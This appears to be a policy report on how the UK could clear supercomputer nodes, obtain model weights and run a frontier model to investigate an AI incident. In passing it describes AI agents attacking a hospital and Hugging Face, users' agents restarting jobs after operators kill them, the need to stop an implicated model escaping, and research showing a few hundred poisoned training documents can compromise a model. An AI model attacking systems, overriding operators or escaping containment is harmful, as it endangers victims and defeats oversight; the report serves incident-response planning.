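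A research paper by AISI staff that named the machine and gave the GPU-hours used would be stronger evidence, as would regular figures for how much of its track AISI uses. Either would help show whether the institute could act fast. Staff who use Isambard-AI every week will already have working accounts, software that runs on its Arm-based processors and some idea of what tends to break. If they had only a right to use it, they would have to sort all that out during the emergency.

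A rehearsal would be better still, and even one would probably reveal more than another policy paper. AISI could pick a large open-weight model, pretend it had attacked a hospital, and time how long staff took to get the model running on nodes from AISI's own share.

### The government's plans for AI incidents

British ministers acknowledged that AI systems might escape human control before they had published much about how they would respond. The House of Lords Library notes that both the current and previous governments have recognised the risk and supported efforts to reduce it. Narayan, then minister for AI and online safety, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts". The library also notes that planning is difficult because nobody knows how likely such incidents are, what form they would take or when they would come.

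The government went further on 12 October 2026, when Narayan promised in his statement to Parliament to set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He wrote that when an agent causes serious harm, the government must be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) were helping to develop the plans, and more would follow in the "weeks and months ahead". NCSC is the government's technical authority on cyber security, and DCMS has taken over some of DSIT's work on technology.

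The government would be most likely to want the AIRR to find out quickly what has gone wrong. The statement does not mention the AIRR, and BIST, the department that seems to control the machines, is missing from the list of bodies drawing up the plans. Narayan's second job at BIST may make up for this, but the officials who work on AIRR policy need to be involved too. Otherwise the planners could assume that the machines will be available even though no one has settled how to free them.

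In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until it created an inspectorate of just four people in 1833. The comparison suits the AIRR, which has a crisis principle but no published names of the people responsible for applying it.

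Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes Narayan as saying in the speech that DCMS, NCSC and AISI would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments have prepared for, and that responding would require new expertise and capabilities.

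So far, the government has only promised to make plans. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, complained that the announcements contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Her complaint was mainly about regulation, and the government does not need a new law to decide who may divert its own supercomputers, but the lack of a timetable also affects the incident plans.

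The government has been quicker to provide money than procedures. Later in October it announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the institute's annual budget of £66 million, though it is unclear over how many years it will be spent. AISI could use some of the money to rent or buy its own computers, which would reduce its need to interrupt other users at Bristol.

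The government also has to hear about an incident before it can divert the supercomputers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, would require essential services such as hospitals to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government is considering whether to use the bill to collect reports of near misses involving AI too. Polo warned that any new duty might fall only on the victims of an incident, not on AI companies. A hospital could report an attack promptly without knowing that an AI agent was behind it or which model the agent used.

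If incidents are reported late, diverting the supercomputers quickly would matter much less. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that breaches by AI agents keep coming to light months after they happen. His example was an OpenAI agent in the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Some AI emergencies would not need the supercomputers. On 22 October, ten days after Narayan's speech, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times describes it as a race to protect the sites from hackers. The urgent task was to repair software, and hosting one of the models in Bristol would have helped little unless engineers had wanted it to search for more flaws.

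An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, came closer to a case where it might help. On 30 November Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although investigations were continuing. He ordered an urgent inquiry into the cause, asked DWP to have experts draw lessons for the rest of government, and asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. 10 Downing Street did not mention any plan to examine a model, and there may not have been one to examine yet. If investigators traced the attack to an open-weight model, AISI could start work on its own share of Isambard-AI without waiting for BIST's approval.

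## Clearing space on a busy supercomputer

Suppose AISI wanted 256 superchips for two weeks to study a model. That would take 64 nodes, just under 5 per cent of Isambard-AI, and AISI could not count on finding that many free. They would also all have to come from Phase 2, the main part of the machine, which has 1,320 nodes, because the earlier Phase 1 is a separate computer with only 42.

Phase 2 was regularly reaching capacity in 2026, with about 850 projects and 3,800 users, according to *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026), a talk by some of the machine's operators. Every call for access in the first year drew more demand than it could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Even so, the operators could probably clear 64 nodes within a few hours without cancelling anyone's work.

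### Why the wait should be short

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), the university team that runs Isambard-AI, limits each job in the main queue to 24 hours. BriCS's *Job scheduling* explains that the limit shares the nodes more fairly, lets staff install security patches without killing long jobs, and reduces how much work a fault can destroy. Users with longer work have to split it into a series of jobs, each continuing from where the last one stopped.

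In an emergency, this means every job now running will end within 24 hours. If all of them ran for the full 24 hours and their start times were evenly spread, 55 nodes would become free every hour, and freeing 64 nodes would take about 70 minutes. Many jobs are shorter, which would reduce the wait. But a few very large jobs can hold hundreds of nodes and release them all at once, so the wait could also be much longer. A better estimate would require the mix of job sizes, which BriCS does not appear to publish.

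Jobs on Dawn can run longer. The University of Cambridge's *Running jobs on DAWN* gives provisional limits of 36 hours per job and 64 GPUs per user. On the same assumptions, clearing 256 GPUs, a quarter of the machine, would take about nine hours.

### Five ways to free nodes

The table gives rough delays for 64 nodes on Phase 2, counted from when the operators accept an order.

| Method | Likely delay | Who loses out |
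|---|---|---|
| Use nodes set aside for AISI | Minutes | AISI's own researchers |
| Move AISI's job to the front of the queue | One to a few hours, or a day at worst | Users waiting to start |
| Reserve particular nodes as their jobs finish | Up to 24 hours | Users waiting to start |
| Preempt running jobs | Minutes, plus any warning period | Owners of the cancelled jobs |
| Shut out all other users | Minutes if operators cancel jobs, up to 24 hours if they let them finish | Everyone on the machine |

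**AISI's own share.** AISI could cancel its own jobs without asking anyone. The University of Bristol's highlights from the machine's first year include two AISI projects. One, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a few hundred documents planted in a model's training data could compromise it. The other studied how depictions of AI in training data affect a model's later behaviour. AISI can usually pause such work and resume it from a saved copy, so it should lose little.

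If AISI has an allowance of GPU-hours but no nodes of its own, it will have to queue, and the rules on allowances could restrict its jobs. BriCS's *How Isambard works* explains that a job will not start unless its project has enough time left to cover the full period requested, so AISI would need at least 6,144 GPU-hours left to start a 24-hour job on 64 nodes. BriCS's *Resource Management Model* also says projects are expected to use their time evenly, and calls it unfair to use a year's allocation in a month, which an emergency investigation might have to do.

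AISI could start small while it waited. BriCS keeps a small pool of nodes for debugging and other short tasks. Each user can run one job at a time in this pool, on up to four nodes for up to eight hours, and BriCS charges these jobs at one and a half times the normal rate. Four nodes might be enough to begin reading a victim's logs or to check that the investigators' software works. AISI could not run the whole investigation this way, because BriCS forbids large volumes of routine work in the pool.

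**The front of the queue.** Isambard-AI uses Slurm, the same scheduler as Zenith. TU Delft's *Priorities, Partitions, Quality of Service & Reservations*, a guide to another Slurm machine, lists the order in which Slurm normally considers jobs: those that can preempt others, those with a reservation, those in a high-priority queue, and then the rest by individual priority. If the operators gave AISI's job the highest priority, Slurm would collect nodes for it as other jobs ended, so nobody would lose work already done. Some nodes would stand idle until Slurm had all 64, though it could run very short jobs on some of them in the meantime.

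For most investigations this looks like the best choice, since a wait of a few hours would rarely matter.

Operators can reserve particular nodes from a set time. Slurm then starts no jobs on them that would run past that time, so the nodes gradually empty, which operators call draining. This takes longer than using whichever nodes come free first, but investigators might want neighbouring nodes because they are easier to separate from other users.

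BriCS already uses this method for maintenance. Its *Planned Maintenance* announced that BriCS would drain half of Phase 2 on 26 November 2026 for work on the cooling system, while the other half kept running jobs. Half of Phase 2 is 660 nodes, about ten times as many as in this example. The University of Cambridge has drained all of Dawn. Its *CSD3/Dawn Full Maintenance 30th April* (2025) told users that every running job would finish by 07:00 that day and no new ones would start until the work was over.

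A reservation would also help the investigators after their first day. The 24-hour limit would apply to their jobs too, unless BriCS made an exception, so two weeks of work would need at least 14 consecutive jobs. Without a reservation, other users could take the nodes between jobs.

Slurm can preempt a running job by suspending it, cancelling it, or cancelling it and putting it back in the queue. Suspending jobs would not free the GPUs for crisis work, because Slurm does not give a suspended job's GPUs to other jobs, and the job's data stay in GPU memory. The operators would have to cancel jobs, and users would lose everything done since their last checkpoint, when the program last saved its progress.

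In the worst case, all the jobs on the 64 nodes would be almost 24 hours old and none would have saved its progress. Cancelling them would waste about 6,144 GPU-hours on those nodes. If every job saved its progress hourly, the average loss would be half an hour per superchip, or 128 GPU-hours in total. Cancelling a large job to free a few of its nodes could lose more, because it also stops work on its other nodes. Operators could avoid much of this loss by cancelling small jobs that had only just started.

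A few minutes' warning would also help by letting programs save their work. In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) expected the main storage system to accept up to 1,980 gigabytes of data a second. At that speed, 64 nodes could save all their GPU memory, about 25 terabytes, in about 12 seconds, and all of Phase 2 could do so in just over four minutes. Real programs would take longer because other users share the storage, and some would not respond to the warning because they save only at fixed times. Still, ten minutes should be enough for a program designed to save on request.

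BriCS's administrators may suspend or cancel jobs to protect the health of the service. To do so for any other reason, they would probably want an order from UKRI, which has discretion over use and prioritisation under the machine's funding terms, according to Williams and Alam in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*.

**Shutting everyone out.** Operators could also clear the whole machine, but this would displace about 3,800 users to free 20 times as many nodes as the investigators need. Two weeks of this would use up about 1.8 million GPU-hours. It would make sense only if the investigators could not safely share the machine with anyone, or if the model was already running uncontrolled on it.

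### What could slow the operators down

Jobs on Isambard-AI occasionally get stuck as they finish and continue to occupy their nodes, so some nodes may not be free when they should be. Users cannot release them by cancelling the job, and in April 2026 BriCS's *Known Issues* listed no workaround except waiting for an automatic clean-up. Operators may be able to restart the affected nodes, but it would be simpler to clear a few more nodes than the investigators need.

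Users' own AI agents create a newer problem. Gilham and colleagues found that some agents restart a task immediately after an operator kills it, so in an emergency operators should reserve the nodes before cancelling the jobs on them. Otherwise, the same users' agents might fill the nodes again. Some automated programs also check the queue ten times a second, which has overloaded the scheduler. If operators cancelled hundreds of jobs at once, many more agents might start checking what had happened.

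A fault in the shared storage could stop the investigators as well as everyone else. Gilham and colleagues describe an incident in which one user had built up about a billion small files. The storage system can hold only a fixed number of files, whatever their size, and the machine went down when the storage reached that limit. BriCS then limited how many files users can keep. The fault would also have stopped reserved nodes, because they use the same storage.

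BriCS does not seem to publish a full record of outages, so it is hard to say how often Isambard-AI is unavailable. On 23 November 2026, BriCS's *Service Status* listed no known problems with Phase 2. BriCS's *Archived issues* includes a period in August 2025 when nobody could reach Phase 1, but does not give its length.

Dawn's record is clearer and worse. One of the chillers that cool Cambridge's data centre failed on 7 August 2025. The university ran no jobs that night and suspended the service over the following weekend. It allowed short jobs on 11 August, restored more of the service on 13 August and closed the incident on 21 August, two weeks after the failure. The University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption*, last updated in March 2026, lists a shutdown of up to eight days in December 2026, on provisional dates, which could leave Dawn unavailable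 in an emergency.

Staff time may be the tightest limit. BriCS has about 35 people, fewer than one for every 100 users, and they would have to clear the nodes while answering complaints from displaced users. Setting up accounts for extra investigators should be quick. Once a project is approved, the application portal creates its accounts, storage and permissions in seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*.

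### The cost of diversion and of an idle reserve

Running 256 superchips for 14 days takes 86,016 GPU-hours, or about 16 hours of Isambard-AI's full capacity. If the 850 or so projects split this equally, each would lose about 100 GPU-hours, roughly one node for a day. One project, which trains language models for Welsh and other British languages, has used more than half a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

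Keeping the same 256 superchips idle all year would cost about 2.24 million GPU-hours, enough for 26 such investigations one after another.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues estimated the total cost of Isambard-AI at more than £300 million over five or six years, including electricity and staff. Dividing £300 million by all the GPU-hours the machine could supply in that time gives a rough cost of £1.05 to £1.26 per GPU-hour. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the machine is sometimes down and £300 million is a minimum.

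| | Idle reserve of 256 superchips | The same superchips in ordinary use, preempted when needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours lost to users in a year with no incident | 2.24 million | None |
| GPU-hours lost in a year with one two-week investigation | 2.24 million | 86,016, plus up to about 6,000 of wasted work |
| Approximate cost of that year | £2.3 million to £2.8 million | £90,000 to £116,000 |
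| Time to start | Minutes | Minutes, plus any warning period |

With one investigation a year, the idle reserve would cost at least 24 times as much. It would save at most a few minutes compared with preemption, or a few hours compared with moving AISI's job to the front of the queue. Those hours would matter mainly if an attack were still going on.

Operators could fill a reserve with jobs whose owners have agreed to interruption. This would be nearly as good as an idle reserve at sparing officials from choosing whose work to stop. Commercial cloud companies already sell spare capacity this way at a discount, and Amazon gives as little as two minutes' notice. COSMA, a supercomputing service at Durham University, has similar "pauper queues", where projects that have used up their allocation can keep running, but only on nodes that would otherwise be idle.

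The University of Bristol has its own share of the machine, and BriCS makes one-off awards from it when there is spare computing time. BriCS could direct that work to 64 chosen nodes and tell users that it might cancel their jobs at ten minutes' notice, which some might accept. The nodes would stay busy, and AISI could have them almost at once. Some users would have to change their programs to save progress on request, and those who couldn't would need to run elsewhere on the machine.

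A small idle reserve could also be reasonable. The UK government said in its Compute Roadmap that public computing had put too much weight on keeping machines full. BriCS likewise ranks quick access to small amounts of computing above total use of the machine, so it can justify the pool for short tasks. Adding a few nodes to that pool would leave far less computing unused than keeping 64 idle, and would let AISI start work while the others drained.

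A pause would hurt displaced users most near the end of a project, because any unused time expires when the project ends. For most projects, BriCS cannot grant extensions or extra time itself and refers requests to whoever made the award. UKRI could promise in advance to extend any project by the length of an emergency pause, so that hundreds of users would not have to apply individually.

### Supercomputers in earlier emergencies

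Governments and laboratories have diverted supercomputers at short notice before, most recently on a large scale for COVID-19. In February 2020 two researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, to screen more than 8,000 compounds for any that might stop the virus infecting cells, and picked out 77. The simulations took a day or two, and they got time quickly because the laboratory could award part of Summit at its own discretion. AISI's share of Isambard-AI should allow a similarly quick start.

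On 22 March 2020 the White House announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which IBM, the US Department of Energy and others had organised within days. Government laboratories, universities and technology companies volunteered time on their machines. Researchers sent short proposals to a single address, and a panel reviewed them and matched them to suitable computers. The consortium aimed to do this in days, whereas an ordinary application for supercomputer time can take months. It eventually had 43 members and supported more than 100 projects.

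The UK joined the consortium through UKRI later in 2020, and COVID-19 researchers got fast-track access to ARCHER, then the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The UK therefore has some experience of putting urgent work ahead of the normal queue, though Isambard-AI and its operating team did not exist at the time.

In October 2021 a committee of the US National Science and Technology Council published a blueprint for a permanent successor, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. Computing centres would agree in advance to provide machines and experts in an emergency, and the machines would do ordinary work until then. A small office would maintain the agreements and run exercises. One model was the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines commit aircraft to the military for use in a crisis.

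Five years later, the US government does not appear to have created it. The closest thing may be the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, but that provides computing for researchers' ordinary projects. The UK's crisis principle could easily go unimplemented too. Volunteers were easy to find in March 2020, when almost everyone wanted to help and much other research had stopped. An incident involving one company's AI model might attract fewer volunteers, so it is more important to have agreements ready.

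Research on "urgent computing" offers a more detailed model. It deals with disasters such as storms and wildfires, where a late forecast is useless. In the mid-2000s Pete Beckman and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago developed SPRUCE, a system that gave trusted people electronic tokens before any emergency. A token holder could submit a job and state how urgent it was. Each computing centre decided in advance how to respond to each level of urgency, from moving the job up the queue to cancelling other people's jobs.

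SPRUCE also kept emergency programs on "warm standby", meaning that staff regularly tested them on the machines where they might run. BriCS could adopt both ideas cheaply. With a token, staff on duty on a Saturday night would know that an order was genuine, and regular tests would show whether AISI's software still worked after the latest update to Isambard-AI.

A later European project, VESTEC, applied urgent computing to wildfires, mosquito-borne diseases and space weather. Its researchers looked at using several supercomputers together, so that an urgent job could run on whichever had room. This is a good way to shorten the wait for a weather or disease model, but with a closed AI model, every extra site would be another place from which someone could steal the weights.

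The scheduling methods should transfer well, because Slurm clears nodes the same way whatever program will run on them. The rest of the COVID-19 experience is less useful. Those projects were open science, so researchers could describe their work to a review panel, run it on any suitable machine and publish the results. Their software was not secret and was unlikely to attack the computer it ran on. Before starting an implicated model, operators would also have to isolate the cleared nodes from other users and check that the model could not escape, which might well take longer than clearing the nodes.

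## Getting access to the model

Operators at Bristol could probably clear 64 nodes within a few hours, but investigators would need a copy of a model's weights to examine it there. To get the weights of a closed model, AISI needs the developer's consent or a legal order, and as of late 2026 British law does not seem to provide an order designed for this.

### Downloading an open-weight model

An open-weight model usually comes as a set of large files, with a description of the model's structure and a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Investigators need the right version of each. Developers often publish several versions under similar names, and other people publish altered copies. To check a download, investigators can compute each file's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the original.

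AISI could do most of the work of getting models before any incident, by keeping its own copies. After an attack, a developer might withdraw its model, or the site hosting it might be in trouble itself, as Hugging Face was in July. Twenty large models of 2.1 terabytes each would take up 42 terabytes, or two or three large hard drives. AISI could then start testing a suspected model as soon as it had nodes.

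Investigators will probably use this route more often. Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

### Using a closed model from outside

The developer of a closed model could send AISI a copy of the weights, or keep them and let AISI use the model through an API. With an API, the AIRR can do only supporting work, and much of that does not need a supercomputer. For example, if investigators built a replica of a hospital's network and let the model attack it, the developer's computers would produce each command, and ordinary servers in Britain could carry it out in the replica and send back the result.

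The developer's response to the incident could also end API access. At a parliamentary hearing on 13 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to act if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them about a dangerous model. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company could halt the training or release of a model it controlled, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith said his company would take a model off the market if an agency showed convincing evidence of danger.

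Those promises would help protect the public, but if a developer withdrew a model completely, investigators would have nothing to test. AISI should ask the developer to keep a private version running. If that is too dangerous, the developer should at least preserve the weights of the exact version involved, because a later version might behave differently.

Duff Gordon also said that OpenAI does not always control its models when other companies host them. A cloud company may therefore hold a copy of a closed model, though its contract with the developer would presumably forbid it to give AISI the weights.

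### What AISI's agreements provide

AISI has voluntary agreements with the main developers that give it access to models before release, The Indian Express reported in October. Developers sometimes switch off safeguards for AISI's tests. For example, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters off, according to The Next Web.

Without handing over any weights, a developer can give AISI a private connection to an unreleased model and turn off the filters on the developer's own computers.

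There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has sent AISI the weights of a closed model. It could have happened in secret, because AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, as The Indian Express reported in May. But a company that will not tell AISI how it trains its leading models would probably be at least as reluctant to hand over a finished one.

Agreements to share models for pre-release testing might also exclude models that the developer never means to release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running such a model, an OpenAI research model that was already capable of doing harm.

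AISI could ask developers to add terms for incidents, covering internal models as well as products. A developer would agree to preserve the weights, instructions and transcripts as soon as it suspected one of its models, and would name someone who could approve a transfer at short notice. The terms could also settle where the copy of the model would run and when AISI would delete it. Developers would also want security conditions, and might refuse to put their weights on a machine that thousands of other people use.

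### Whether the law can force a developer to help

AISI cannot demand access to a model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the October hearing that AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one AISI considers dangerous. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, accepted that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

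At the same hearing, Booth-Smith said rules for AI companies should be mandatory, and Duff Gordon said some of them should be, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind and Meta did not support mandatory rules. A company can welcome a duty to report incidents and still oppose a power to take its weights, so these positions are limited evidence of how companies would view such a power.

The committee published its conclusions on 18 November. It listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's protections, and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator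 could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and suspend services.

Such a regulator might still struggle to obtain weights from abroad. The committee acknowledged that companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The UK could threaten to suspend a company's British services, which would put some pressure on a company with many British customers but very little on a company with none.

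The government has not adopted the committee's plan. On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also wants other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street announced no power to compel access. It said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not yet passed, would bring data centres within cyber security rules, but did not mention access to AI models.

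Some general police powers might help. When the police investigate a serious crime, they can ask a court for a search warrant or an order to produce evidence. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, officers searching a building can also demand electronic information accessible from it. In principle, this might include model weights that a company's London staff could open from their desks. Using the power this way would be unusual, and the company would probably challenge it.

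The police would also need to suspect a crime. That should be easy if someone had told an agent to attack a hospital. It would be much harder if the agent had attacked on its own during a test, because British hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended.

British investigators could ask the American authorities for legal assistance in getting material held in the United States, but this often takes months. An agreement between the two countries that took effect in 2022 lets investigators order some data directly from American companies. The two governments designed it mainly for communications and customers' data, so investigators might be able to use it to get the transcript of an attacker's sessions with a model, but probably not the model itself.

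American officials may gain stronger powers than British ones. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the bill became law, AISI might learn more about some models from its American partners, but it could also have to wait for them to finish their reviews.

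### The autumn 2026 access dispute

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the US government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations only. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test it, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

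De Zoete confirmed the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and that its relationships let it test those that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* described Politico's two unnamed sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president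 on cyber security. The official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request. It said AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

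On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When a reporter asked about access, he said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
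| AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 in September | De Zoete's letter |
| The White House asked both companies to hold models back | Unnamed American and British sources |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Plausible, but neither side appears to have confirmed it |
| OpenAI withheld a particular model | None of these reports identifies one |
| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan's public statement |
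| AISI had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models by then | Narayan's general assurance, which named neither company's models |

The request probably happened, because officials in both countries described it and it fits the June executive order. Its connection with Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Anthropic's launch announcement supports the connection. According to Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, the company said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. But at about the same time, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the policy covered every new model, either American testers had finished with Astra first or OpenAI did not follow the policy.

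*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The other reports name only Mythos 5.1, so the second refusal may just have been of the general request.

Access to Google's model does not show that the White House had changed its mind, because Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. Narayan's assurance was about testing, which AISI can do through an API, so it does not suggest that any developer had agreed to send weights to Britain.

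After an incident, the same approach could delay investigators by several weeks. If the US government had taken 30 days to examine the model first, starting on the day OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, AISI would have waited until 19 August. Officials might move faster in a real emergency, especially if the victim was a British hospital, or more slowly if the model had revealed a flaw in American systems.

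### Whether US export rules could block a transfer

The US government could probably stop an American company from sending weights to the UK, and it could do so within a day. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including those living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer because the order was hard to comply with otherwise, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI.

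Although that order was temporary, a similar one would leave AISI with very few options. Anthropic could not send it a copy of the weights or let it use the API, and British investigators could not get access by flying to San Francisco either. A copy already in Bristol would keep running, but the US government could press the UK to delete it, and the developer's terms might also require deletion.

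It is less clear whether a company needs a licence to export weights when no such order is in force. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exemptions for close allies, including the UK. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. A developer's lawyers would probably still want written approval from the Commerce Department before the developer sent any weights, particularly after June's order.

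AISI could ask for that approval in advance, as part of an agreement between the two governments on investigating incidents. The US government might accept if the agreement gave its own investigators the same access and let it set some conditions. The approval could still lapse or change with a new administration, so some risk would remain.

Open-weight models largely avoid this problem. US export rules generally do not apply to material anyone can obtain, and a Chinese developer's model need not pass through the United States.

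### How long the transfer would take

Once everyone had agreed, moving the model would be quick. A model with slightly more than a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up about 2.1 terabytes, or 16,800 gigabits. In April 2024 Williams and Alam described Isambard's connection to Janet, the UK's academic network, as two 10-gigabit-per-second links through the University of Bristol. They planned to replace these with two direct 100-gigabit-per-second links.

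| Speed | Time to move 2.1 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 2 gigabits a second, a tenth of the 2024 connection | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 20 gigabits a second, the full 2024 connection | 14 minutes |
| 200 gigabits a second, the planned connection | 84 seconds |

It is unclear whether the faster connection is now in service. A real transfer would take longer than the last two figures in the table, because other users share the connection and the sender's own network may be slower. Investigators would also need to check each file's hash on arrival. If the developer did not trust the network, one of its employees could fly an encrypted drive from San Francisco in about 11 hours.

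Getting permission to use a model would probably take far longer than transferring it, and replacing the 2024 connection with the planned one would shorten the transfer by less than 13 minutes. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and reached its agreement with METR nine days later, although it was cooperating and METR asked only to read records and question staff. When Narayan made his statement, Mythos 5.1 had been out for nearly six weeks, but he did not name it among the models that AISI was testing.

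## Running and examining a frontier-size model on this hardware

Once investigators have a model's weights, they need enough GPU memory to hold them. A model with about a trillion weights would need roughly eight nodes of Isambard-AI, or 0.6 per cent of the machine. Most of the analysis would fit on those eight nodes, though some of it would run much faster on more nodes. Only retraining all of the model's weights would require hundreds of GPUs regardless of the deadline. If the model's software was written for other chips, getting the model to run could take longer than the computing.

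### Memory and links in the three machines

A GPU works fastest on data in its own memory. BriCS's *System Specifications* lists 96 gigabytes (GB) of GPU memory for each superchip in Isambard-AI. Dawn's GPUs have 128 GB each, according to UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025). The University of Cambridge has put eight GPUs in each Zenith node. AMD (2025) lists 288 GB for each of these GPUs and about 2.3 terabytes for a set of eight.

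| | Isambard-AI | Dawn | Zenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,362 | 256 | Not published |
| GPUs per node | 4 Nvidia H100s, inside superchips | 4 Intel Max 1550s | 8 AMD MI355Xs |
| Memory per GPU | 96 GB | 128 GB | 288 GB |
| GPU memory per node | 384 GB | 512 GB | 2,304 GB |
| Links from each node to the others | 4, at 200 gigabits a second each | 4, at 200 gigabits a second each | Not in Cambridge's guide |

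Each superchip in Isambard-AI also has 115 GB of usable memory attached to its central processor, which brings a node's total, including GPU memory, to 844 GB. The GPU can reach the central processor's memory at about 900 GB a second, according to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, so investigators could use it for weights that don't fit in GPU memory. But the GPU reads its own memory several times faster, so a model that relied heavily on the extra memory would run slowly.

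Data move much more slowly between nodes than within them. Isambard-AI and Dawn have one 200-gigabit link for each GPU, which carries 25 GB a second. A GPU in Isambard-AI can exchange data with the central processor beside it 36 times as fast. In Zenith, each GPU has a direct link of 160 GB a second, counting both directions, to each of the other seven in its node.

### Why splitting a model slows it down

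A language model produces its reply one token at a time. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers, often around a hundred, each with its own weights. If the weights don't fit on one GPU, operators have to split them across several, and those GPUs have to exchange results for every token.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's result, and the GPUs typically have to combine these parts twice per layer before any can continue, so a model with 100 layers would need about 200 exchanges for each token. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each GPU or node a block of whole layers, so a model spread over eight nodes needs only seven handovers between nodes for each token.

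Each handover is small. A list of 10,000 two-byte numbers is 20 kilobytes, which a 25 GB-a-second link can carry in under a microsecond. Starting an exchange and waiting for the slowest GPU usually takes longer than moving the data, so reducing the number of exchanges helps more than shrinking them.

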